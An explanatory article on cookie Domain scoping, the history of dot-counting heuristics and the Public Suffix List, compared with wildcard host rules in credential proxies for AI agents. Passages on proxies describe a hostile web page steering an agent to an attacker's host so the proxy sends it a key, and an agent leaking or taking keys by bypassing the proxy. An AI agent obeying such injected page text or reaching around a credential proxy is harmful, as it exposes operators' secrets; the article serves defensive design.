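# Cookie domain rules, the public suffix list and wildcard host rules for agent credentials

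## How cookies and credential proxies decide which hosts receive a secret

A cookie is a short piece of text that a web server gives to a browser, which sends it back on later visits. Many sites use one to keep a person logged in. The cookie then works like a temporary password, and anyone with a copy can act as that person. An API key does a similar job for programs. It is a string that a service issues to a customer and accepts as proof of who is calling its API (application programming interface), the part of the service that other programs call. Browsers have had to decide which servers may receive a given cookie since 1994. More recently, people who run AI agents have started to put a program called a credential proxy between the agent and the internet, and it has to decide which servers may receive a given API key. Both decisions rest mainly on the name of the destination.

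### Host names and who controls them

A host name, such as api.example.com, identifies a server on the internet. It consists of labels separated by dots, and control over it passes from right to left. A registry is the organisation that runs a domain such as com and lets others obtain names under it. Whoever obtains example.com can then create api.example.com or a.b.c.example.com without anyone's permission. Under co.uk, registration happens one label further left, so a business registers example.co.uk and can then create shop.example.co.uk itself.

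So com and co.uk serve the same purpose, although com has one label and co.uk has two. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), a revision of the technical standard for cookies, calls such a domain a public suffix. A public suffix plus the next label to its left is the registrable domain, which browsers treat as the unit of ownership.

| Host name | Labels | Public suffix | Registrable domain |
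|---|---|---|---|
| api.example.com | 3 | com | example.com |
| shop.example.co.uk | 4 | co.uk | example.co.uk |
| alice.github.io | 3 | github.io | alice.github.io |

The last row, github.io, stretches the definition a little. Bingler and his co-editors describe suffixes that a public registry controls, but github.io belongs to a company, GitHub, which gives its customers names under it for their own websites. Here, such a company acts as a registry, and each customer is a tenant, meaning someone who controls one subdomain of a domain that other customers share.

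A program cannot tell from a hostname alone where one party's control ends. The names api.example.com and alice.github.io have the same shape, but the owner of example.com probably runs the first, while someone outside GitHub runs the second. Browsers therefore look up the boundary in the public suffix list, a file that volunteers maintain.

### A cookie in one exchange

HTTP, the protocol of the web, has almost no memory: by default a server handles each request as if it had never seen the browser before. Cookies supply the memory. In an example from Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, a server adds this header, a line of metadata, to its response:

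`Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Domain=example.com`

The cookie's name is SID and its value is the long string, here a session identifier by which the server will recognise the visitor. The rest are attributes, which tell the browser where the cookie may go. The browser stores all of it. On its next request to a host within that scope it adds a header of its own:

`Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`

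The browser returns only a cookie's name and value, without its attributes, so the receiving server cannot determine from the header which host set the cookie or which other hosts receive it.

A cookie's Domain attribute determines which hosts receive it. With Domain=example.com, the browser sends the cookie to example.com and to every host beneath it, at any depth. *Cookies* (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), a further redraft of the standard, defines a matching host as one that either equals the domain or ends with a dot followed by the domain. The dot ensures that the browser compares whole labels, so api.example.com matches example.com, but badexample.com, which anyone might register, does not.

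If the server omits the Domain attribute, the cookie is host-only, and the browser returns it only to the exact host that set it. If api.example.com sets a cookie with Domain=api.example.com, the cookie also goes to v2.api.example.com, so naming the host is less restrictive than omitting the attribute, even though it looks more careful. Bingler (2026), in *Cookies*, warns server authors that some existing browsers treat a missing Domain attribute as if it held the current host name, and so send the cookie to subdomains as well.

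A browser ignores the whole cookie if its Domain attribute does not cover the host that sent it, so api.example.com may set a cookie for itself or for example.com, but not for www.example.com or v2.api.example.com. Browsers that use the public suffix list also stop a site under com from setting a cookie for all of com.

The Path attribute narrows a cookie's scope within a host, so the browser sends a cookie with Path=/account only with requests for addresses under /account. This gives little protection. Bingler and colleagues point out that a page at one path may be able to read another path's cookies through a script, and that a response from /foo/bar can set a cookie for /qux. The remaining attributes don't change which hosts receive the cookie. Secure restricts it to encrypted connections, HttpOnly hides it from scripts in the page, SameSite limits its use in requests that other websites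 trigger, and Expires and Max-Age set its lifetime.

Barth's text of 2011 is still the published standard. The revision won approval with the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025), a notice from the steering group that approves internet standards, but Bingler, West and Wilander (2026), in *Cookies*, still label their text an Internet-Draft in November 2026. (All these documents call the browser a "user agent". The phrase is decades old and has nothing to do with AI agents.)

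### A credential proxy in one exchange

An AI agent here means a program in which a language model chooses which commands to run and requests to send. To open a pull request on GitHub, the agent needs access to a GitHub key. The simple way to provide access is to put the key where the agent can read it, but the agent may then print the key into a log or send it somewhere it should not go, perhaps because a web page it was reading told it to. A credential proxy is a program outside the agent's environment that holds the real key and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests.

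fnox's *Credential proxy*, the manual page of a command-line tool for secrets, has a typical case. The operator, meaning the person who sets up the agent and the proxy, writes a rule with these parts:

- the secret, GITHUB_TOKEN
- the domain, api.github.com
- the header that may carry the secret, Authorization
- the permitted methods (GET, POST and PATCH) and paths (anything under /repos/example/)

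The agent starts with a GITHUB_TOKEN variable that holds a placeholder instead of the real key. It puts the placeholder in the Authorization header and sends the request to the proxy. To read the encrypted request, the proxy uses a temporary certificate authority that the agent's software is configured to trust. The proxy then checks the real server's certificate and compares the request's domain, method, path and header with the rule. If everything matches, it replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. By default, it refuses requests to hosts that have no rule. If the response contains the key, the proxy replaces it with the placeholder before passing the response to the agent.

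Docker's *Manage credentials*, the manual for a tool that runs agents in isolated environments, describes a variant in which the proxy recognises the destination, looks up the matching credential and overwrites the authentication header, so the header the agent sends hardly matters. The agent sees at most a placeholder for the key. In both designs, the agent must also have no other route to the key. An agent that can read the operator's files can bypass the proxy and take the key from wherever the operator stores it.

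The host rule is the part of the rule that names the destination. It can name one host exactly, as above, or be a wildcard such as *.example.com, where the asterisk stands for the part of the hostname the operator has left open. The wildcard base is the part after the asterisk and its dot, in this case example.com.

### Who can answer at a matching host

A cookie's Domain attribute and a credential proxy's wildcard host rule both match hosts by the ends of their names. Both are safe only if everyone who can answer requests at a matching host can be trusted with the secret.

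An exact rule is fairly easy to assess because the operator only needs to know who runs api.example.com. A rule for *.example.com requires knowing everyone who has a subdomain from the owner of example.com, including people who get one after the rule is written. If the owner is a hosting company, those people are its tenants. fnox's guidance is to use a wildcard only for domains that the operator controls or fully trusts. This is sound advice, but the operator still has to work out which domains qualify.

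Different parties can run services on the same host. Browsers do not separate cookies by port (the number that distinguishes services on one machine), so a host's cookies are available to every service there. Bingler and colleagues therefore tell server owners not to keep sensitive cookies on a host shared by parties who distrust each other. fnox's proxy is stricter about ports and sends keys only over HTTPS on port 443.

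Encryption does not ensure that a secret reaches only the host it was meant for. When a proxy verifies a server's certificate, it confirms only that the server has a valid claim to the name it is answering under. Suppose a tenant called Mallory has legitimately obtained mallory.example.com, and the proxy's host rule is *.example.com. Her certificate is genuine, so the check succeeds and the proxy sends her a key that the operator meant for api.example.com.

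Sending the secret only when somebody makes a request doesn't protect it, because an attacker may be able to cause that request. Bingler and colleagues describe cookies as a form of ambient authority because the browser attaches them according to the request's destination, even if another party who has never seen the cookie chose that destination through a redirect or a form. A credential proxy that overwrites headers works the same way. If a hostile web page persuades the agent to call mallory.example.com, only the host rule can stop the proxy from sending the key there. A proxy that inserts the secret only in place of a placeholder is slightly safer, since the request must contain the placeholder in the right header. But a web page that can persuade the agent to make the request can probably persuade it to add the header too.

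### Who chooses the scope

A server chooses a cookie's scope, and the browser limits that scope because some servers are hostile. The scope must include the host that set the cookie and must not be a public suffix. As long as the browser knows the right suffixes, it never sends the cookie outside the registrable domain the cookie came from.

The operator chooses the host rule for a credential. The danger is that the operator is wrong about who runs the hosts under a domain, not that they want to steal the key. A proxy also has no sending host to test the rule against, so an operator can attach one key to two unrelated domains. Docker deliberately supports this for unrelated services that share a credential. No cookie can have such a scope, so a proxy that copied the browser's checks would block something operators legitimately need.

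Docker's kits fall in between. A kit is a package of agent configuration, which a third party can write, and it declares the domains that should receive a credential. The operator must approve those domains before a third-party kit can use the credential. The third party proposes the scope, much as a server does for a cookie, and the operator checks it, as a browser would.

A session cookie usually expires, and Bingler and his co-editors give two weeks as a reasonable lifetime. But a fixed API key commonly works until somebody revokes it, so a mistake in a host rule can harm the operator long after the request that exposed the key.

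### Two kinds of harm

If scope rules are too loose, a browser or proxy may send a secret to the wrong host, which is a failure of confidentiality. It may also accept a false value from the wrong host and later present it as genuine, which is a failure of integrity. Discussions of cookies often confuse the two.

Suppose a browser allowed cookies for all of co.uk. If shop.example.co.uk set its login cookie that widely, every other co.uk site the visitor opened would receive this secret and could use it to impersonate the visitor. A hostile co.uk site could also set its own cookie for co.uk, and the browser would send it to shop.example.co.uk along with the shop's real cookies. Bingler and colleagues mention only the second attack when they explain why browsers reject public suffixes such as co.uk.

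An attacker can use a false cookie to enter a victim's account without taking any secret from the victim's browser. In session fixation, the attacker plants a session identifier he already knows in the victim's browser. When the victim logs in, the server attaches the victim's account to that identifier, which the attacker then uses to enter the account.

The public suffix check does not stop a host from setting a cookie that the browser will send to other hosts under the same registrable domain. The server at foo.site.example can set a cookie for site.example, perhaps replacing one set by bar.site.example, and the browser will send the new cookie to bar.site.example. Because the Cookie header contains only names and values, bar.site.example may be unable to tell that cookie from its own.

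A fixed API key is fully exposed to the first harm. If the proxy sends it to Mallory's server, she can copy it from the header and use it against api.example.com from any machine. Removing the key from her response, as fnox does with echoed secrets, keeps it from the agent but doesn't affect her copy. The second harm doesn't apply, because the operator puts the key into the proxy's store and a host has no equivalent of Set-Cookie with which to replace it. Mallory can send the agent a false answer, but so can any host the agent can reach, with or without a credential.

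Not all credentials are fixed. Some services use OAuth, a sign-in scheme in which the client receives a token and later exchanges it for a new one. Docker's proxy can handle these exchanges for the agent, in which case it stores a value from a server's response. For such tokens, it matters which host may supply the new value as well as which hosts may receive it.

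## Limiting cookie domains by counting dots, 1994 to 2004

For roughly the first ten years of cookies, browsers had no public suffix list to show whether one party or many controlled the names under a Domain value. They relied on the spelling of the value, mostly by counting its dots. Netscape began this in September 1994, when it released the first public test version of its Navigator browser with support for cookies.

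### Netscape's two-dot and three-dot rule

Netscape's *Persistent Client State HTTP Cookies* gives a two-part rule for cookie domains. The first part, tail matching, allowed a host to set a cookie only for a domain that contained it. Browsers still enforce this limit with a later form of the same suffix comparison.

The second part sets a minimum number of dots based on the top-level domain, the last label of a name. A Domain value needs at least two dots if it ends in com, edu, net, org, gov, mil or int, and at least three otherwise. Netscape wanted to exclude values such as .com, .edu and va.us.

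The arithmetic only works if the value starts with a dot and that dot counts. (The specification is careless about this, since its own example, acme.com, has one dot and would fail.) With the leading dot included:

- .example.com has two dots and needs two, so the browser accepts it.
- .example.co.uk has three and needs three, so the browser accepts it.
- .co.uk has two and needs three, so the browser refuses it.

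All three answers are right. Lou Montulli, who wrote the specification, posted a version to a mailing list in April 1995 that required two dots in every domain, which would have allowed .co.uk. Masinter (1995) replied that this didn't work outside the US. He also doubted that anyone could tell from a name's syntax who had authority over it, and suggested leaving the feature out if it was unreliable. The three-dot clause handles his British example but doesn't resolve his doubt about relying on syntax.

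Some names have their ownership boundary further left than the required number of dots reaches. *History of the Public Suffix List* (2021) gives the example of a Massachusetts library, mln.lib.ma.us, which ideally would share no cookies with anything else under lib.ma.us. But .lib.ma.us has three dots, so the rule allows cookies to be set for that whole domain.

The rule could also stop a legitimate owner from sharing cookies across its own subdomains. In 2000 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates top-level domains, announced seven new ones, including info. Because info was not among Netscape's seven endings, .example.info needed three dots but had only two. According to the same history, browsers at first refused such cookies, so www.example.info could keep a cookie for itself but could not share it with forum.example.info. This probably wasn't true of every browser. A developer's comment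 in *not storing when domain has less than two dots*, a bug report from Mozilla, the open-source project that grew out of Netscape's code, describes only a two-dot check, which .example.info would pass.

### The standards of 1997 and 2000

In December 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, asked a small group to write a proper specification. David Kristol of Bell Labs led the group, which included Montulli. Kristol had proposed a simpler scheme in which the browser returned information only to the server that had sent it. The group started from Netscape's cookies instead, mainly because browsers and servers already used them. Netscape's cookies could also be shared between hosts, which was useful for a business that ran its shop on shop.biz.com and took payments on pay.biz.com, since both servers needed to recognise the same customer.

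The group worried that sharing cookies could cause the same confidentiality and integrity failures within a single company. If shop.biz.com set a cookie for .biz.com, the browser would also send it to info.biz.com, whose administrators might have no reason to see it. And info.biz.com might set a cookie with the same name and a different meaning, either by accident or in a deliberate attack, which would confuse the shop's software.

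For the second worry, the group had browsers return a cookie's domain along with its value, so that a server could check whether the cookie was its own. It also wrote new limits on the Domain attribute. Under the IETF's *RFC 2109*, published in February 1997, a browser rejects a cookie in any of these cases:

- The Domain value does not start with a dot, or has no embedded dot, meaning a dot with text on both sides.
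- The host that set the cookie is not within the domain.
- The part of the host name in front of the Domain value contains a dot.

Under the last test, x.foo.com may set a cookie for .foo.com, but y.x.foo.com may not, because y.x contains a dot. The group meant to limit sharing to one additional level as a compromise between usefulness and security.

The standard dropped Netscape's list of seven endings, which helped the owner of example.info but exposed everyone under co.uk. Suppose the server at example.co.uk sends a cookie with Domain=.co.uk. The cookie passes every test because the value starts with a dot and has another in the middle, the host is within the domain, and the rest of the host name, "example", contains no dot. The browser then sends the cookie to other.co.uk and every other site under co.uk. A cookie that covers a whole public suffix is called a supercookie.

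The one-level test would stop www.example.co.uk from setting a cookie for .co.uk, but the owner can set it from example.co.uk instead. For .co.uk, the 1997 standard is weaker than Netscape's written rule.

While the group was working, Marc Solomon asked whether a server could instead list the hosts that should receive its cookie. Honest servers would then not have depended on a guess about who owned which hosts, but a hostile server could still have listed its victims. The group refused because it wanted to keep it difficult for sites to share information. Benjamin Franz objected that sites would share it anyway, by covert methods that were harder to detect.

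In the next version, RFC 2965 (October 2000), Kristol and Montulli moved cookies to a new header, Set-Cookie2, because Navigator and Internet Explorer handled unfamiliar attributes in the old one differently. Internet Explorer had returned a cookie's maximum age in place of its name and value. They added a Port attribute, which could restrict a cookie to certain ports, and a .local domain for company networks whose hosts have one-label names. They kept the embedded-dot and one-level tests, with an exception for .local, so a cookie for .co.uk still passed.

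In January 1998 Kristol told the group's mailing list that he had concluded that inferring administrative control from domain names was inherently flawed. He illustrated the problem with two invented companies. One owns example.com and may want to share cookies among its servers, such as product.example.com and v1.product.example.com. The other owns mall.com and rents shop1.mall.com and shop2.mall.com to separate shops, which should not see each other's cookies. The group looked for a better approach but could not agree on one, so it published domain-based rules.

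### What the browsers did

According to Mozilla's *netlib Cookies*, none of Netscape's browsers complied with RFC 2109 as of 1998. They didn't follow Netscape's own specification either. The record of how Netscape found this out is public because a developer later copied it into a bug report, slok00's *Cookie not set error*.

In October 1998, visitors who requested a flight schedule on Air New Zealand's website kept getting the same form back. Another site had set a cookie for .co.nz, and Navigator was sending it to the airline's server along with the airline's own session cookie. The server's software was written to handle only one cookie, so when it received two, it failed to find the session identifier, treated the visitor as new and issued another cookie. Judson Valeski, a Netscape engineer, found that nobody had written the code to enforce the third dot. He thought it would be easy to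 add but sure to break somebody's site, since Navigator had behaved this way since version 1.0. The airline's supplier worked around the problem by having the server search the whole Cookie header.

The flaw became public two months later. Lineham (1998), in *Security Flaw in Cookies Implementation*, reported that every version of Navigator and Internet Explorer that supported cookies appeared to have it, and linked to a working demonstration. Lineham also found that the text browser Lynx asked the user before accepting a cookie for .co.nz. In *cookie bug (not in lynx)*, pardy (1998) passed on this finding but worried that a newer release of Lynx would accept such a cookie without asking if the user had chosen to accept all cookies.

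Netscape's next attempt borrowed the one-level test from RFC 2109. Netscape developer Steve Morse called this a band-aid because it stopped a.b.co.nz from setting a cookie for .co.nz but did not stop b.co.nz. The test also broke Yahoo Mail. A server named f5.mail.yahoo.com was setting cookies for mail.yahoo.com without the leading dot, and Netscape's code wrongly treated this as an attempt to reach two levels up. Netscape patched the test for Yahoo, but it was still too strict, and in February 1999 Netscape turned it off by default, leaving a hidden setting to turn it back on. The comment in the code reads, "Although this is the right thing to do(tm), it breaks too many sites." Lineham complained in *Navigator cookie security* (1999) that Netscape was still telling users it had fixed the flaw.

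Morse had also considered enforcing the written three-dot rule, but it would still have allowed a cookie for .k12.ny.us, which covers schools across New York. He then suggested treating every two-letter ending as a country and requiring an extra dot in those domains. Montulli replied that he had proposed this years earlier and that it didn't work because many foreign sites had valid domains with only two dots. He wrote that he had known about the problem since 1994 and that the only plausible solutions were a system for tracing offenders or one for approving cookies by signature, both very complex.

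The developers also disagreed about how much the flaw mattered. One of them, Jim, argued that a site that sends its cookies to all of co.nz is itself at fault, and that a well-written server can ignore cookies it doesn't recognise. On this view, the worst result is wasted bandwidth. Morse came to agree, and later wrote that the flaw was neither a security nor a privacy attack, since a site could give away only its own cookies.

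This argument holds for confidentiality, at least for sites that scope their cookies carefully, but it doesn't address integrity. If an attacker sets a cookie with the same name as the server's session cookie, the server can't ignore it as unfamiliar.

### The advisories of 2004

*Multiple Browser Cookie Injection Vulnerabilities* (Johnston, 2004) described that attack. In its example, the attacker registers attacker.ltd.uk and lures the victim to it. The site sets a cookie for .ltd.uk with the same name as example.ltd.uk's session cookie, which prepares a session fixation attack for the victim's next login to example.ltd.uk. Johnston worked for Westpoint, a British security company whose own website was under ltd.uk.

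Johnston tested four browsers, and their rules for a Domain value differed:

| Browser | Rule | .co.uk | .ltd.uk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Firefox 0.9.2 | Needs an embedded dot | Accepts | Accepts |
| Internet Explorer 6.0 | Also refuses some short or common labels before a country code | Refuses | Accepts |
| Konqueror 3.1.4 | Same as Internet Explorer | Refuses | Accepts |
| Opera 7.51 | Looks up the domain in DNS | Refuses | Refuses |

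Internet Explorer and Konqueror refused cookies for a two-label domain if its first label had at most two characters, or if that label was com, net, mil, org, gov, edu or int in front of a country code. This rule protected co.uk because "co" is short, but it did not protect ltd.uk, plc.uk, nhs.uk or police.uk. It would also have stopped a company that owned ab.de from sharing cookies among its own hosts.

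Bastian (2004), in *KDE Security Advisory*, had confirmed the problem in Konqueror three weeks earlier. The problem affected KDE, the desktop software that includes Konqueror, up to version 3.2.3, and also exposed sites under firm.in. KDE told Johnston it would fix this with a list of 32 top-level domains, including uk and nz, under which a cookie domain needs three dots.

Opera's method was the only one that didn't depend on how a domain was spelled. Opera looked up the Domain value in DNS, the system that translates host names into network addresses, presumably because a company's domain usually has a server and a suffix usually does not. Jim at Netscape had suggested much the same in 1998 and thought nothing else had a chance of working. But a lookup can only show that a name has an address. Kristol's mall.com would probably have its own website and so pass, even though separate shops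 hold the names beneath it.

Johnston rated the risk as low. The victim has to follow a link, and a website can protect itself by issuing a new session identifier after login. Microsoft recommended this protection when it declined to commit to a date for a fix. Mozilla's developers had known of the flaw for years. In July 2004, dwitte opened a new report on it, *fix cookie domain checks to not allow .co.uk* (2004), which Mozilla closed about three years later.

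Users did come across supercookies in the meantime. In March 2002, dsmutil reported in *Cookies are accepted for top-level domains* that an advertisement on a British page had set a cookie for .co.uk, but could not find the page again. Mozilla-fraggle-rock also reported a suspicious cookie in *Comment 8 for bug 44062*, and concluded that someone was exploiting the flaw for an unknown purpose. Such cookies may come from an attack, tracking or a careless server, and neither report shows which.

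### Why no count can work

A browser cannot reliably decide which Domain values to accept by requiring a fixed minimum number of labels. It should accept example.de, which belongs to one owner, and refuse co.uk, but both have two labels. In February 2000, Lineham used the name companyname.de to point out that the specifications wrongly assumed that every country divides its domain into categories.

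KDE's fix, which uses a separate number for each top-level domain, handles that pair. It can't handle Kristol's pair, example.com and mall.com, because they have the same ending and the same number of labels, but the subdomains of example.com belong to one party and those of mall.com belong to many. For the same reason, a credential proxy can't distinguish the wildcard *.github.io from *.example.com by counting labels.

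The point in a domain name where control passes to someone else depends on the policy of the registry or company that assigns the names below that point, and that policy can change while the names stay the same.

A rule that requires too few dots lets strangers set cookies for each other's sites, while one that requires too many stops owners from sharing cookies among their own hosts. When owners cannot share cookies, users see a broken site and blame the browser, as Netscape feared with Yahoo Mail. Most users never notice cookies set by strangers, which may be why browser makers tolerated that error for so long. The maintainers of the Public Suffix List accept that no algorithm can find the level at which people register names, because each registry has its own policy, so someone has to list the suffixes.

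## The public suffix list and its matching algorithm, 2005 to 2011

In 2005 and 2006 Mozilla's developers decided to list public suffixes explicitly instead of guessing where domain ownership changes. According to *History of the Public Suffix List*, they replaced an inconsistent collection of heuristics and exceptions with a single file, effective_tld_names.dat, whose first public version dates from March 2007. "Effective top-level domain" was Mozilla's early term for a public suffix.

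Kristol's examples mall.com and example.com each contain one dot, so counting dots can't distinguish them. A list can, but only if someone knows about mall.com and adds it.

### Building the list

Mozilla could not know every registry's policy, so it asked each registry to maintain its own entries and email any changes for the list's maintainers to merge, according to the project's wiki page, *Public Suffix List*. The maintainers now handle changes on GitHub. The wiki page gives confidentiality as the reason for the project, whereas the cookie standards give integrity as the reason for the same check.

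Other browser makers also adopted the file. The Public Suffix List website names Firefox, Opera, Internet Explorer and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, as users. It also names Qt, a toolkit for building applications, which has used the list to restrict cookies since version 4.7.2. Chromium's *Registry-Controlled Domain Service*, a short guide to part of the browser's code, says that Chromium keeps its own copy of the list and uses it to find a host's registrable domain, which it needs when deciding whether one host may read or write another's cookies. The *History* tentatively suggests that every browser had moved to Mozilla's list by 2021.

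The list existed before any official written procedure for using it. In January 2009 Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML standard, was drafting his own steps for testing a name against the list, and Gervase Markham of Mozilla replied with a first attempt at an official version. The version that programmers came to use is on record because Hodges (2014), in *publicsuffix.org/list/#specification (aka list format, definitions, algorithm)*, copied it from the project's website to a mailing list about cookies. According to the Public Suffix List website, the maintainers moved its text to GitHub in February 2022.

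### The format of the file

The list is a plain text file with one rule on each line. These lines, with most of the file left out, show the main kinds:

```
// ===BEGIN ICANN DOMAINS===
com
co.uk
*.ck
!www.ck
// ===BEGIN PRIVATE DOMAINS===
github.io
```

A line that starts with two slashes is a comment. On any other line, software reads only as far as the first space. The rest of the format consists of three kinds of rule:

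- A plain rule, such as com or co.uk, names one public suffix, without a leading dot.
- A wildcard rule, such as *.ck, makes every name directly under ck a public suffix. The asterisk stands for exactly one whole label, so w*.ck is not a valid rule.
- An exception rule, such as !www.ck, takes a name back out of a wildcard.

In the public suffix list, an asterisk means almost the opposite of what it means in a credential proxy's host rule. An operator who writes *.example.com wants to treat all the matching hosts alike. In the list, *.ck marks a boundary between unrelated holders of names, whether their names are under different suffixes, such as co.ck and org.ck, or under the same one.

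The .ck domain belongs to the Cook Islands, where people normally register names under a category such as co.ck, as in example.co.ck. The wildcard rule *.ck saves the maintainers from listing each category, but it also covered www.ck, an ordinary website. In 2011 a user called joat222 noticed that the site existed even though the list treated its whole name as a suffix. A developer explained that people could still visit the site, but that www.ck could not set a cookie for www.ck (which it was not trying to do) and that Firefox coloured the name in the address bar slightly wrongly.

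The developer asked whether browsers should make a general exception for websites whose whole name looks like a suffix. Markham preferred to add exceptions one at a time, as people found them, and asked for a patch covering www.ck and a similar site, www.gt. The fix went into Firefox 11. The wildcard is a limited shorthand because it represents only a registry's general policy, and the maintainers learn of exceptions to it only when someone reports them.

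The file stores names in Unicode, so a rule can contain accented letters or Chinese characters. DNS uses an encoding called Punycode, in which bücher becomes xn--bcher-kva. Software has to convert the rules and the host name to lower-case Punycode before comparing them, or it may miss a matching rule.

### The ICANN section and the private section

At first the list covered only suffixes that registries run. In November 2009 Opera asked Mozilla to add operaunite.com. A new feature, Opera Unite, put a small web server inside the browser and gave each user a name of the form server.username.operaunite.com. Opera had restricted these servers, but they still had ways to set a cookie for all of operaunite.com, and listing the domain would limit the damage.

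Google's appspot.com and blogspot.com were added next, although Mozilla undid the blogspot.com addition for about two years. The *History* found no objection at the time to including domains that were not real top-level domains. As more companies applied, developers discussed whether the two kinds of entry belonged together. After a discussion that began in 2011, the maintainers split the file into an ICANN section and a private section.

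The Public Suffix List website defines a public suffix as a domain under which internet users "can (or historically could) directly register names". The historical case matters because a registry may stop selling names under a suffix while earlier customers keep theirs, and those customers still need protection from each other.

Mozilla describes two groups in the private section. The first is businesses that sell names much as a registry does, such as CentralNic, which owns eu.com and us.org. The second is cloud providers, including Amazon, Google, GitHub, Heroku, Microsoft and Red Hat.

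A company has to apply to add its own domain to the Public Suffix List. According to a mirrored copy of the application form, the list's maintainers ask the applicant to prove control of the domain by publishing a DNS record that links to the request, and to keep at least two years on the domain's registration. The applicant must also confirm that it understands the entry could break its own website's cookies. Once example.com is a public suffix, browsers no longer let the company set a login cookie for example.com and use it at both www.example.com and account.example.com.

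Some software leaves out the private section. PublicSuffix, a library for the Elixir programming language, includes it by default but lets the programmer turn it off. For foo.github.io, the library gives these answers:

| Setting | Public suffix | Registrable domain |
|---|---|---|
| With private rules | github.io | foo.github.io |
| Without private rules | io | github.io |

Either answer can be right, depending on the purpose. Nobody should be able to get a certificate for *.co.uk, but GitHub may reasonably want one for *.github.io, so a program that checks certificates may need to know which section a rule comes from. For cookies, ignoring the private section would put all of GitHub's tenants in one registrable domain, and alice.github.io could then set a cookie that the browser sends to every other tenant.

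### The matching algorithm

The specification that Hodges copied finds the public suffix of a host name in six steps:

1. Convert the host name and the rules to lower-case Punycode and split each into labels.
2. Compare every rule with the host name, label by label, from the right. A rule matches if each of its labels is either identical to the corresponding label or an asterisk. The host name may have labels left over.
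3. If no rule matches, use the default rule, which is a single asterisk.
4. If an exception rule matches, use it. Otherwise, use the matching rule with the most labels.
5. If the chosen rule is an exception, remove its leftmost label.
6. The labels of the host name that line up with the chosen rule are the public suffix. Adding the next label to the left gives the registrable domain.

The table applies these steps to seven names:

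| Host name | Rule used | Public suffix | Registrable domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| www.example.com | com | com | example.com |
| a.b.example.co.uk | co.uk | co.uk | example.co.uk |
| user.github.io | github.io | github.io | user.github.io |
| foo.bar.ck | *.ck | bar.ck | foo.bar.ck |
| www.ck | !www.ck | ck | www.ck |
| bar.ck | *.ck | bar.ck | none |
| mysite.example | * (default) | example | mysite.example |

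For user.github.io, the rules io and github.io both match. The algorithm chooses github.io because it has more labels, so a company's entry can move the boundary to the left of the one its registry set. If the private section is turned off, the algorithm uses io instead and gives a different answer without an error.

In foo.bar.ck, the asterisk in the rule *.ck matches "bar", so the suffix is bar.ck, even though that name isn't in the file. The algorithm doesn't check that bar.ck exists.

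The name www.ck matches both *.ck and !www.ck, which have the same number of labels, and the exception rule, !www.ck, takes priority. The algorithm's fifth step removes the exception's leftmost label, leaving ck as the public suffix. This makes www.ck an ordinary registrable domain that can share cookies with its subdomains. Without that step, the algorithm would return www.ck as the suffix and the exception would have no effect.

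The bar.ck row has no registrable domain because the name has no label to the left of its suffix. A program that uses this algorithm needs to handle that result explicitly. If it treated two missing registrable domains as equal, for example, it would group bar.ck and github.io under the same owner.

Hodges's copy also includes a more complicated example from Japan, in which *.jp and *.hokkaido.jp are both rules. For foo.bar.hokkaido.jp, both rules match and the longer one applies, so the suffix is bar.hokkaido.jp. The wildcard would also make pref.hokkaido.jp a suffix, but an exception lets that host set cookies for its own name.

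The maintainers usually change the list a few times a week, and they ask on the project's website that applications download a new copy at most once a day. The answers in the table may therefore be out of date, and anyone who relies on one should check the name against a fresh copy.

### Names with no rule

Under Markham's 2009 draft, a name that the list did not cover, such as intranet or localhost.localdomain, produced no match, and the program using the list would have to decide what to do. The later specification has a default rule, so it always gives an answer. Mozilla explains that this rule treats an unlisted top-level domain the same way as com or net, where people register names directly.

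This default is a reasonable guess, but it can be too strict or too permissive. On a company network with hosts called wiki.corp and mail.corp, it makes corp a public suffix, so the two hosts can't share a login cookie even though one company runs both. If the registry for a new country domain sold names under categories such as co and org, the default would treat an unlisted co as an ordinary registrable domain, and every business under it would be exposed to supercookies again.

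The default also covers a small omission in the wildcard rules. The rule *.ck has two labels, so it does not match the one-label name ck, but the default makes ck itself a public suffix anyway. To make the file's intent clearer, Markham, under his Mozilla user name gerv, proposed writing a plain rule beside every wildcard in *Add "foo" rule for all occurrences of "\*.foo" in PSL*. Mozilla closed the proposal without adopting it.

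### RFC 6265 brings the list into the cookie standard

Mozilla and other browser makers were using the list before any cookie standard mentioned it. The first standard to do so was Barth's RFC 6265, published in April 2011, which specifies how browsers should handle a cookie whose Domain value is a public suffix. According to a note in the standard, this step is essential because attacker.com could otherwise interfere with example.com by setting a cookie for com.

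Because the set of suffixes changes over time, the note also recommends that browsers use an up-to-date list "if feasible", and gives Mozilla's as an example. The recommendation uses the word SHOULD, which in IETF standards means that a programmer may set it aside for a good reason. A browser could therefore comply with RFC 6265 while using a different list, an old one or none at all.

Barth defined a public suffix in nearly the same words as Bingler and colleagues, so his definition also left out company-run entries, although the list he recommended already contained operaunite.com and appspot.com. Opera's request shows that browser makers intended company-run entries to restrict cookies too. A programmer who relied on the definition alone could easily miss this.

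### How the revised standard treats a new cookie

The revision by Bingler and colleagues sets out the checks in order. The requesting host, in their terms, is the host to which the browser sent the request and from which it is now receiving the cookie. The browser proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the value of the last Domain attribute in the header, skipping any value longer than 1,024 bytes and ignoring a leading dot. If there is no usable value, it treats the domain as empty.
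2. If the value is a public suffix, it compares the value with the requesting host. If they are identical, it empties the domain. If they differ, it ignores the whole cookie.
3. If the domain is still not empty, it checks that the requesting host domain-matches the value. If so, it stores the cookie for that domain and its subdomains. If not, it ignores the cookie.
4. If the domain is empty, it stores a host-only cookie.

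Browsers now ignore a leading dot in the Domain value. Under the 1997 rule, they rejected any value that did not start with one.

Domain-matching compares the endings of two strings by whole labels, as in the earlier example of api.example.com and badexample.com. The revision adds that if the two strings are not identical, the host must be a name and not an IP address. Otherwise a server at 192.0.2.7 might set a cookie for 2.7, and the browser would send it to unrelated machines whose addresses end in the same two numbers. Control over an IP address doesn't pass from right to left, so a shared ending isn't evidence of common ownership.

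Here is how the checks work on some of the names used so far:

| Requesting host | Domain value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| shop.example.co.uk | .example.co.uk | Stored for example.co.uk and its subdomains |
| shop.example.co.uk | co.uk | Ignored, because co.uk is a public suffix |
| shop.example.co.uk | other.co.uk | Ignored, because the host does not domain-match |
| alice.github.io | github.io | Ignored, because github.io is a public suffix |
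| github.io | github.io | Stored as a host-only cookie |
| www.ck | www.ck | Stored for www.ck and its subdomains |

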